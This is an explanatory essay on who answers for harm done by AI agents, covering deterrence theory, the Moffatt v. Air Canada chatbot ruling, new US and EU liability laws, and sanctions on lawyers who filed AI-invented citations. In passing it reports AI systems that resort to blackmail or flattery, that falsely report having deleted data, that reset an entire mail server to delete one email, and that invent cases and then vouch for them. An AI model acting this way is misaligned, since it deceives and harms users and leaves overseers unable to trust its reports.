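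*Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of offenders and found a link between a preference for money now and crime in general, but only weak evidence of a link with violence. Of the two studies that followed people over time, one found that this preference predicted the number of convictions among 411 British men, and the other found that it did not predict violent or property crime among 215 Dutch parolees with substance use disorders.

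For people who answer for AI agents, this evidence favours quick, fairly certain penalties over distant, severe ones. A monthly audit that catches half of all careless approvals and costs the approver a bonus would probably deter carelessness more than a remote chance of prison.

### Asking a model whether it would wait

Researchers often measure time preference by asking people about it. Participants in the British study were asked at 18 whether they would rather have £10 now than £20 in a year. Anyone can put the same question to a language model and, with enough such questions, calculate a discount factor from its answers.

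That number would describe how the model answered under one prompt. The model may choose to wait if the prompt tells it to answer as a grandmother saving for her grandchildren, but it may take the £10 if the prompt describes a gambler whose debts are due on Friday.

People's answers also change. In an experiment that Sebalo and colleagues include, 40 prisoners who had watched someone choose the later reward chose it more often themselves for up to a month. That influence lasted after the prisoners had stopped watching, whereas a prompt affects a model only while it is in the text the model is working from, and the next user can replace it with the opposite instruction.

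Engineers can also alter a model's preferences from inside. Hu and Rong describe research by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence the model's preferences and how often it resorts to blackmail or flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues say this does not imply the model has any subjective experience.

A model's stated choice therefore does not show that it has a stake in the result. A model that chooses £20 in a year will receive no money at either date, and the conversation will end long before the money is due. The Swedish children may also have been choosing between imaginary sums, but they had real futures, and their answers were associated with what they did as adults. A model would provide comparable evidence if it repeatedly gave up some success at its present task to protect a later outcome,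 under many different prompts and without being told to.

### Too little to lose

Having little at stake also causes trouble among humans. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would leave him owing $100,000 the same as one that would leave him owing $30,000, because he loses everything in either case.

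In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. A person with too little money to pay for the harm minimises the cost of care plus his own expected loss, which is smaller. Suppose a precaution takes $5,000 worth of effort and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 20% to 10%. It is worth taking because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. But under strict liability it reduces the expected loss of a man with $30,000 by only $3,000, so he won't take it.

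A negligence rule, under which he pays only if he failed to take proper care, gives him a stronger incentive. If he spends $5,000 on the precaution, he owes nothing even when an accident happens, so he avoids an expected loss of $6,000. Shavell shows that this advantage disappears when the person's assets are low enough. Someone with $10,000 in assets would skip the precaution under either rule.

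An agent with no property of its own is an extreme case, and a company that holds only enough money for its agent's server costs is not much better. Shavell considers several remedies, most of which could apply to AI agents:

- **Compulsory insurance** makes the owner pay in advance for the expected harm. It encourages care if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and adjust the premium. Otherwise it removes the incentive, since the insurer pays either way. An insurer could easily check whether the pottery shop had switched on its payment ceiling, but not whether Colin was paying attention.
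- **Minimum assets** ensure that there is something to seize. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell warns that such rules may keep out some people with few assets when it would be better to let them take part. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars' worth of damage but has an expected harm of only about $100,000. A $2 million requirement would exclude owners who could afford the expected harm.
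- **Liability for someone else**, such as an employer or a parent company, reduces risk to the extent that this other party has money at stake and can control what happens. The pottery shop met both conditions, whereas Colin met neither very well.
- **Safety regulation** can require the precaution directly, but only if the regulator knows which precaution to require.

Shavell's last remedy is criminal punishment, especially prison. Prison can deter people without money because they still have years of freedom to lose. That helps with a human who uses a company with no assets to avoid liability, but an AI agent has no freedom to lose.

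### Whether anything registers the punishment

Hu and Rong argue that the problem is more fundamental than a lack of property. Even if an agent had a bank account and a registered name, a fine might not change the software that made the decision. They call the missing element "consequence reception", which occurs when a penalty produces a lasting change in whatever generates a system's future behaviour.

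They set out four conditions for this, and Colin meets all of them. He is a distinct individual, so the written warning is only about him. He will still be the same person next month, when a second warning would add to the first. If he learns the lesson, it will outlast his memory of that Monday. It will also affect what he does the next time he sees 160 refunds on his screen.

In Hu and Rong's view, current AI agents meet none of the four. An agent is a combination of a model, instructions, tools, stored notes and passwords, and its owner can copy, reset or replace any of them. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it is in use. Telling the agent that it has done wrong therefore only adds text to what it is reading, and the agent loses the lesson when that text is removed.

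Hu and Rong compare this with patients who have damage to a particular part of the front of the brain. These patients can explain the rules of a gambling task and predict the results of their choices, yet they keep making harmful ones. Similarly, an agent might write a good apology for 400 mistaken refunds and then issue another.

One reply is that training does change later behaviour. If the developer adds the pottery shop's bad night to its training data and releases a better model, every shop that uses the new version benefits, whereas Colin's warning can improve only Colin's behaviour.

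Hu and Rong accept that such an update affects future action but deny that it is enough. Copies of the old model may still be running elsewhere, and later training may undo its effect. They also think accountability requires the agent to remain the same, and it is unclear whether the improved model is the same agent that issued the refunds.

That last requirement seems too strict when the aim is to prevent harm. If the developer withdraws the old version and the new one stops making the mistake, the potters have no reason to care whether it counts as the same agent. Identity matters much more for retribution, because punishing a substitute would be unjust. Old copies and forgotten lessons are practical problems that a company can deal with through version control and repeated testing.

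The argument that AI agents can be retrained is weaker on deterrence. A fine does not change a model's weights, so it still has to work through someone at the company who has something to lose. That person has to decide that retraining is worth the money, and usually does so after the harm.

Engineers might one day build agents that do register penalties. Hu and Rong suggest combining emotion representations like those in Claude with an outside penalty signal and a way for the model to keep learning while in use. They admit that this might create something capable of suffering, and say they are not arguing for building it. An agent that loses something when people discover its mistakes would also have a reason to hide them, as employees sometimes do.

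Until such agents exist, Hu and Rong would allow high-stakes uses only under a human who can intervene as fast as the agent acts, is liable in proportion to that control, and cannot be stripped of the power to stop the agent. This rule is much stricter than requiring a name on a form. To meet it, the engineer with forty changes a day would need fewer or slower agents.

### Building agents to obey the law

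Another approach is to build agents that follow the law without being threatened. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. The law would require developers to build agents this way. It would also place legal duties on the agents themselves, which would be a considerable change because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, the law now always addresses its commands to human beings.

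Earlier writers on law-abiding machines mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in difficult cases.

An agent that reliably obeyed the law would refuse the bribe without having to do the purchasing manager's calculation, even if it had nothing to lose and no chance of being caught. It could also refuse its owner, so the health insurer that one of Masley's readers imagined could not use it to deny claims illegally.

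O'Keefe and colleagues propose adding this to liability for developers, deployers and users. They think it would be most useful where liability is a weak safeguard, as in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state. They worry that a government could staff its offices with "AI henchmen", agents that carry out unlawful orders more readily than human employees would.

The proposal depends on people to train agents to follow the law and to check the result, because O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect agents to follow it by default. An owner who profits from an illegal act has a motive to undo that work. The law is also often unclear, and an agent that refused every doubtful request would be of little use.

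Many harms involve no lawbreaking that an agent could recognise. Refunding buyers for late parcels is lawful, so a law-following agent that misread the pottery shop's records would still have issued all 400 refunds, and the makers would still have needed someone to pay them back.

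## Air Canada's chatbot and the company that answers for its software

The potters could recover their $24,000 because the shop's contracts promised them a share of each sale. Someone who loses money by believing a company's software may have no such promise, and the company may deny that it is responsible for the software. Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over $880. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay.

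### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept claims after the trip. An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38.

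Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and was still writing to the airline in February. A representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though it has since circulated as the airline's own. Air Canada's actual argument was odder, because taken literally it would also have freed the airline from answering for its human staff.

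Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it and loses by it. Moffatt had to establish five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The information was untrue or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.
3. The airline had been careless. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but could not say why customers should trust one part of the site more than another.
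4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Nothing would have told a customer which part of the site was wrong.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Rivers's decision rested on treating the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website", so that its words were the airline's words. He therefore did not have to ask whether software can act for a company as an employee does, or know how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never told him. The conversation took place about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been following a script. The same reasoning would also apply to a language model that made up the 90-day rule.

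The decision does not bind other courts because it came from a small-claims tribunal. It also did not settle whether a company can disclaim what its chatbot tells people, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms but failed to submit the relevant ones.

The tribunal member awarded Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. His calculation contains two $10 errors, both of which reduced the award. By his own figures for fares, taxes and charges, the damages should have been $670.88. Human decision-makers make arithmetic mistakes too, but other people can find them when the reasons are written out.

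Air Canada was the only party held to account. The decision does not name whoever wrote or approved the chatbot's answer, and it imposed no consequences on any employee. The airline could easily have changed the outcome by correcting the answer or, later, by paying the refund. Its attempt to shift responsibility to the chatbot failed.

### Three legal routes to the company

Moffatt won on a negligence claim, which usually requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so a court looks at how people chose, tested and supervised it. In the pottery shop example, a court would probably start with the managers' decision to leave the payment ceiling off.

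A negligence claim has two weaknesses for an injured person. A company that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if its agent did great damage, and carelessness can be hard to prove. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a 2026 preprint by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that the same harmful output could result from too little testing, from a risk the company knowingly imposed on its users, or from a restriction meant to prevent something worse. Without the system's logs and the developer's instructions, an outsider can rarely tell which of these was the cause.

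Under product liability, the injured person does not have to show that anyone failed to take reasonable care, but must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Such claims are mainly against the manufacturer, so they would do little against an airline that had bought its chatbot from another company. They also require software to count as a product, a question the European Union has only recently settled.

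A third route is the law of agency, in which an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. The relationship arises when the principal indicates that the agent should act for them, the agent agrees, and the principal keeps the right to control the agent. The principal is then responsible for what agents do within the authority they were given, including their mistakes. A related doctrine, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

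Cheong and colleagues argue that these rules fit AI agents badly despite the shared name, partly because it is hard to work out who is acting for whom. An earlier version of their paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, gives the example of a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight. The traveller may feel like the principal but is at best a third party dealing with the airline.

In another example, a literary agency uses software to pitch a new author's book to publishers. The author is the principal and the agency is the agent. The software doesn't qualify as a subagent, someone the agent appoints to help, because it can't be personally liable to the author or put the author's interests ahead of the agency's, as a subagent must. The paper concludes that the agency would have to take full responsibility for what its software does.

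Then there are the duties that a human agent owes a principal. Cheong and colleagues discuss loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and argue that each presupposes motives or judgment that AI agents lack:

- **Loyalty.** The law assumes that human agents are tempted to serve themselves, and gives them something to lose if they do. An AI agent has no such temptation, but its developer can build other people's interests into it. In one test of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
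- **Disclosure.** An agent must tell the principal what the principal would want to know. One AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names, which were in fact still in the text it was working from.
- **Care.** Courts compare a broker or a lawyer with a competent member of the same profession. AI agents have no profession to supply such a standard, and one of them reset an entire mail server in order to delete a single email.
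- **Obedience.** An agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones, which requires knowing who the principal is. One AI agent gave administrator access to somebody who had merely copied its owner's display name.

Under *respondeat superior*, courts decide whether an employee was acting within the job by asking whether the mistake was foreseeable in that kind of work and whether the employee was pursuing a private purpose. Drunkenness on duty can fall within a sailor's job but not a truck driver's. An AI agent doesn't get drunk or tired and has no private errands, so these tests give a court little guidance.

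Most of this criticism concerns what an agent owes its principal, but Moffatt was a customer. A customer needs the airline to stand by what its chatbot says, whether or not the chatbot is loyal to the airline. The poor fit is therefore a bigger problem for people who use AI agents to act for them and expect a loyalty that nobody has promised.

It is harder to say where a company's responsibility to customers ends. Suppose someone coaxes a chatbot into selling them a ticket to Toronto for $1. If a human agent had made the offer, a court would ask whether the customer could reasonably have believed the agent had authority to make it. The customer would probably lose under that test and under Rivers's approach, since Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance and it would not be reasonable to rely on a $1 fare.

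### Laws against "the AI did it"

Two American states have passed laws to stop defendants from blaming the software. *AB 316* (2025), a briefing on California's bill by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, says there were no examples of this defence succeeding. It cites Moffatt's case as a failed attempt, but wrongly attributes Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The bill's supporters did not want to wait decades while companies tried new versions of the argument in court.

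Utah's legislature acted first. Its original provision, the Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), took effect in May 2024, and a new chapter replaced it a year later. Under the current chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with the violation.

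This rule applies only to statutes that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would not directly affect an ordinary negligence claim like Moffatt's. It also covers only systems designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer and produce unscripted answers. It would not cover a chatbot that recites a script, and it probably would not cover an agent that issues refunds without talking to anyone.

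The chapter also contains a safe harbour, but only for its separate rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI. A business cannot be fined for breaking those rules if its chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout. The safe harbour does not protect the business if the chatbot gives a false price.

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is much broader. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and connects it with the old IBM page. If computers cannot be accountable but make decisions anyway, the people who built, modified or deployed them must answer for those decisions.

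The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even where it showed that someone else was at fault. They did not defend the excuse itself. The final text expressly lets defendants use any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether another person or company was partly to blame.

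Those exceptions leave defendants with much to argue. If the potters sued the shop for negligence in California, the shop could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have expected the agent to misread the "delivered" column. That would be hard to believe, because Ruth knew about the column. The shop could also blame the developer for shipping the product with the ceiling off.

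The California law therefore doesn't close Matthias's responsibility gap. He worried about machines whose behaviour nobody could foresee or control, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The law stops defendants from using the software's autonomy itself as an excuse, but it creates no new liability.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive covers AI systems and cloud services, but not bare source code or free software supplied outside commercial activity. It treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The provider can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a safety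 update while it still controls the software. It remains fully liable to the victim even if a hacker exploited a weakness in the software.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a defendant to hand over evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. In some technically complex cases, they can presume a defect or a causal link, which the defendant must then disprove.

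The directive would not have helped Moffatt, though, and it would not help the potters either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive is designed for cases such as a medical program that injures a patient, whereas many mistakes by office agents cost people only money.

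Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made a day earlier. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, and five had made no known public progress.

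Germany has since completed its law, publishing it in the official gazette on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not being sued. As of 4 December, Austria still had no government bill before parliament, as Januschewsky complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Ireland's government had not published a draft either but still said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

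These delays matter because an EU directive binds member states, not companies directly. In a member state that has not passed its own law, an injured person normally cannot sue a developer under the new rules. The old rules still apply in every member state to products put on the market before the starting date.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over someone's carelessness by letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It would also have covered claims against businesses that use AI, including claims for lost money where national law allows them. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

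*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament that October over whether to bring back the rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody hesitates to blame the manufacturer. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. That answer seems weak on compensation, because the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems and gives an injured person no claim for damages.

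Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible when an agent does harm before anyone sells it. The Product Liability Directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service.

Italy has adopted its own rules without waiting for the EU. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system ways to obtain evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, is still consulting on whether to treat software and AI as products. The consultation runs until January 2027.

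### Who could have changed the decision

All these rules help an injured person get money from a company. The economist Dan Davies is concerned with whether the people affected by a decision can reach anyone who can change it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he describes an "accountability sink", a procedure that leaves nobody able to change a decision. A familiar example is the airline employee at the gate who must tell passengers that they cannot board. She did not make the policy and cannot change it, and nothing the passengers say to her reaches the managers who made it.

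Davies's test is that people are accountable for a decision to the extent that they can change it. By that test, Colin was accountable for the refunds that went out after eleven o'clock, when he could have pressed the button, but not for the missing payment limit.

A chatbot works very well as an accountability sink because it can take any number of complaints and apologise to thousands of people at once, even if it has no power to grant refunds. Companies could already use a call-centre script for the same purpose, but a script still requires an employee to listen to customers, and she may eventually tell her manager that the policy is absurd.

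Read literally, Davies's test would make an AI agent with access to the payment system accountable for a refund, because the agent can reverse a refund as easily as issue one. The test is more plausible as a minimum condition. People who had no power to change a decision should not have to answer for it, but having that power isn't enough if whoever holds it has nothing to lose.

Air Canada meets this condition as a company. It could have corrected the chatbot and paid Moffatt, and it had enough money for a judgment to matter, unlike the judgment-proof firms that Shavell studied. Inside the company, power and accountability are much less clearly connected. A representative had to answer Moffatt's emails and an employee had to defend the airline before the tribunal, but the decision does not suggest that either had any control over what the chatbot told customers.

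The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt but not to correct the chatbot, so other customers had to rely on the representative's statement that the airline had noted the problem. The size of a payment largely determines whether it leads to a correction, and $812.02 is trivial for an airline.

The incentive is even weaker when few people complain. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong answer, and each loses as much as Moffatt did. If five of them go to a tribunal and win, the airline pays about $4,000, while all 1,000 customers have lost about $671,000. On financial grounds alone, the airline could reasonably conclude that fixing the chatbot wasn't urgent. Moffatt's case embarrassed Air Canada around the world, which may have hurt it more than the judgment did, but the next customer with the same complaint is unlikely to make the news.

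So company liability can satisfy Davies's test only when the cost is large enough for someone with power over the software to notice. Otherwise the company just pays the bill. Disclosure orders may do more than small awards to fix this, because a company that has to produce its test results and internal messages will find it harder to hide who knew about a fault. Cheong and colleagues would go further and require records of which company shaped an agent's behaviour at each stage, and of every time a provider's rules overrode the user's instructions.

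Italy's decree also makes it a crime to leave out mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system when this endangers life or safety. The threat of prosecution gives the person responsible a reason to keep human oversight in place, but the offence would not cover a dispute over a bereavement fare, which endangers no one. Most employees whose software misleads a customer face no personal penalty from a court. Lawyers are an exception, because a judge can sanction the individual who signed the document.

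## Lawyers punished for citations that AI invented

American courts have long used something close to the DRI system. A named lawyer signs each paper filed in a federal court, and a judge who finds the paper improper can fine that lawyer, remove them from the case, temporarily bar them from the court, or refer the matter to the licensing authorities, who can disbar them. Since 2023, lawyers in several hundred American cases have relied on court decisions or quotations that AI made up, so judges have had to decide what a signature means when software did the work.

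### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers in federal civil cases. As Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* sets out, at least one lawyer must sign each paper in his or her own name. By presenting the paper to the court, the lawyer certifies that, as far as he or she knows after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it.

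A lawyer does not break the rule just by misreading a difficult decision. But a decision that doesn't exist is not existing law, and it can't support an argument for changing the law. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a paper after learning that it is false breaks the rule again.

The certification covers the argument and the checking behind it, whether the words came from a colleague, a textbook or ChatGPT. State courts take a similar view. In December 2025 a California appeal court ordered the lawyer Fahim Farivar to pay $7,500 over a brief with invented quotations. According to Bloomberg Government's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the judges held him responsible because he had signed the brief, whether or not he had used AI.

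In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that an earlier version of Rule 11 let judges punish the lawyer who signed a court filing but not the lawyer's firm. Since a 1993 amendment, the firm has normally been held responsible too. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means.

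### Mata v. Avianca

Judge Castel's June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, which made the problem famous, describes a lawyer who signed in that way. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the treaty that governs international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the work.

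Their firm's research service gave Schwartz little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he mistook for a powerful search engine. He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. When he then asked for case law, and later for more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

LoDuca filed the brief on 1 March 2023. He had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not tell him what was in it.

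In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on holiday, but it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from ChatGPT attached. Schwartz had already searched for the main case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it, but he didn't mention this in the affidavit. A close reader of the *Varghese* excerpt would have had doubts, because it begins with a claim over one man's death and then becomes a different man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board.

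Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. He admitted the truth to the court only in late May, after the judge threatened LoDuca with sanctions.

Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and he did not punish anyone for using ChatGPT. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, the law in his part of the country required him to find bad faith, which is more than carelessness. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the brief without any inquiry, swearing to an affidavit he knew nothing about and lying about the holiday. Schwartz had done so by keeping quiet about the missing case and claiming that ChatGPT had only "supplemented" his research, when he had done almost no other research. Castel added that the record would have looked quite different if they had confessed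 soon after Avianca's brief or his orders in April.

The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision.

LoDuca could have prevented this by looking up one case. Unlike Colin with the pottery shop's refunds, he had full control over what he signed. Schwartz trusted ChatGPT and LoDuca trusted Schwartz, so delegating the work to software weakened the checking, but it did not shift any legal responsibility.

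### Signers, supervisors and clients

By July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama had concluded that reprimands and modest fines were "insufficient deterrents". *Johnson v. Dunn* (US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) concerns two motions by lawyers defending a former head of the state's prisons. William Cranford drafted the motions, and Matthew Reeves, a partner who supervised him, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford proofread the additions, then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he did not normally check citations that his supervisors had added.

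William Lunsford, who led the group, never saw one of the motions. He approved the other about fifteen minutes after it arrived. He looked mainly at the facts and headings because Reeves had already reviewed it. He had not used ChatGPT and did not know that Reeves had.

The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not fine them. Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, which both of these were, but federal judges can also discipline lawyers under their inherent powers and local rules. The firm, Butler Snow, was not sanctioned. Since 2023, its policy had required lawyers to get written permission to use AI tools for research and to check the results fully.

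Lunsford was therefore punished for another person's use of AI, and he could have caught the invented citations by looking them up. His punishment also shows a limit of this kind of accountability. The Alabama attorney general's office told the court that he remained its counsel of choice, and the judge remarked that reprimands and fines have little effect on a lawyer whose client keeps hiring him.

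When several lawyers work on a document, each may assume that another has checked it. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner put ChatGPT's output into a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. Lead counsel did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. Another court had also sanctioned the partner over a motion with at least 12 invalid citations.

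Judges differ on how severely to treat lawyers who sign a filing they know little about. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a summary of 19 American matters by a company that sells legal data, describes a Mississippi judge who fined two local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from a case over filings they had neither drafted nor reviewed. In Delaware, by contrast, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it.

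Candour has mattered in many of these decisions. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, considered immigration briefs whose arguments came from unlicensed law graduates. The lawyers in charge had not vetted the citations. One of them told the judges three times that AI "was not used", then said it was possible that it had been. According to Vaquill, the court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practice before it for six months, and tied the discipline to their repeated lack of candour.

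The client can suffer more than the lawyer, despite having much less control over the citations. In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 decisions that a lawyer cited did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) explains that he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and so did a further brief. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs.

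Using AI to check AI also failed in Louisiana. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them. He filed the result without reading it, and the judge fined him $1,000.

None of the 19 matters in Vaquill's tracker involves an AI agent that researched, wrote and filed a paper on its own. The closest parallel is a New York case described in Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026). A lawyer let other people use his login for the court's e-filing system to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. In the magistrate judge's view, the lawyer had abandoned a duty he could not delegate. The court later imposed a financial penalty on him and his client jointly and referred him to its grievance committee.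 A court would presumably be no more lenient with a lawyer who gave such a login to an agent.

### Whether the penalties work

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It omits fakes that no court has discussed.

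A database of court cases involving citations that AI invented listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). People representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose, account for 885 of the American cases. Lawyers appear in 587, including 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Many of the courts only gave a warning. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, and where it gives an amount of money, the median is $3,000.

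Simon Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, admits that he had naively expected the publicity about Mata's case to inoculate lawyers against the same mistake. It clearly did not inoculate all of them. But a rising count doesn't show that the penalties have failed, because lawyers now use AI far more and judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes. An invented example shows how much this could matter:

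| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs written with AI | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 5% | 1% |
| Share of those that a court notices | 10% | 30% |
| Cases in the database | 5 | 60 |

Here lawyers have become five times as careful, and the number of cases has still grown twelvefold.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains the growth, since people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a weak objection. Opponents and judges check the briefs in front of them, and hardly anyone has a reason to recheck a brief from a lawsuit that ended two years ago.

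Researchers could settle the question by checking every citation in a random sample of briefs from each quarter since 2022, including briefs that nobody challenged, so that better detection would not affect the result. They would also need to know which briefs lawyers had written with AI, perhaps from an anonymous survey, because wider use of AI could by itself raise the share of briefs with fake citations. To isolate the effect of punishment, they could compare courts before and after their first heavy penalty with similar courts that had not imposed one.

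So far, the evidence on whether sanctions deter lawyers consists mostly of individual stories. These are biased towards failure, because lawyers who read about Mata's case and began checking their citations do not appear in any database. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* reports Failla's finding that the lawyer in the trademark case "was not dissuaded by court orders or the threat of sanctions". A Colorado lawyer received a second penalty in May 2026, less than a year after his first.

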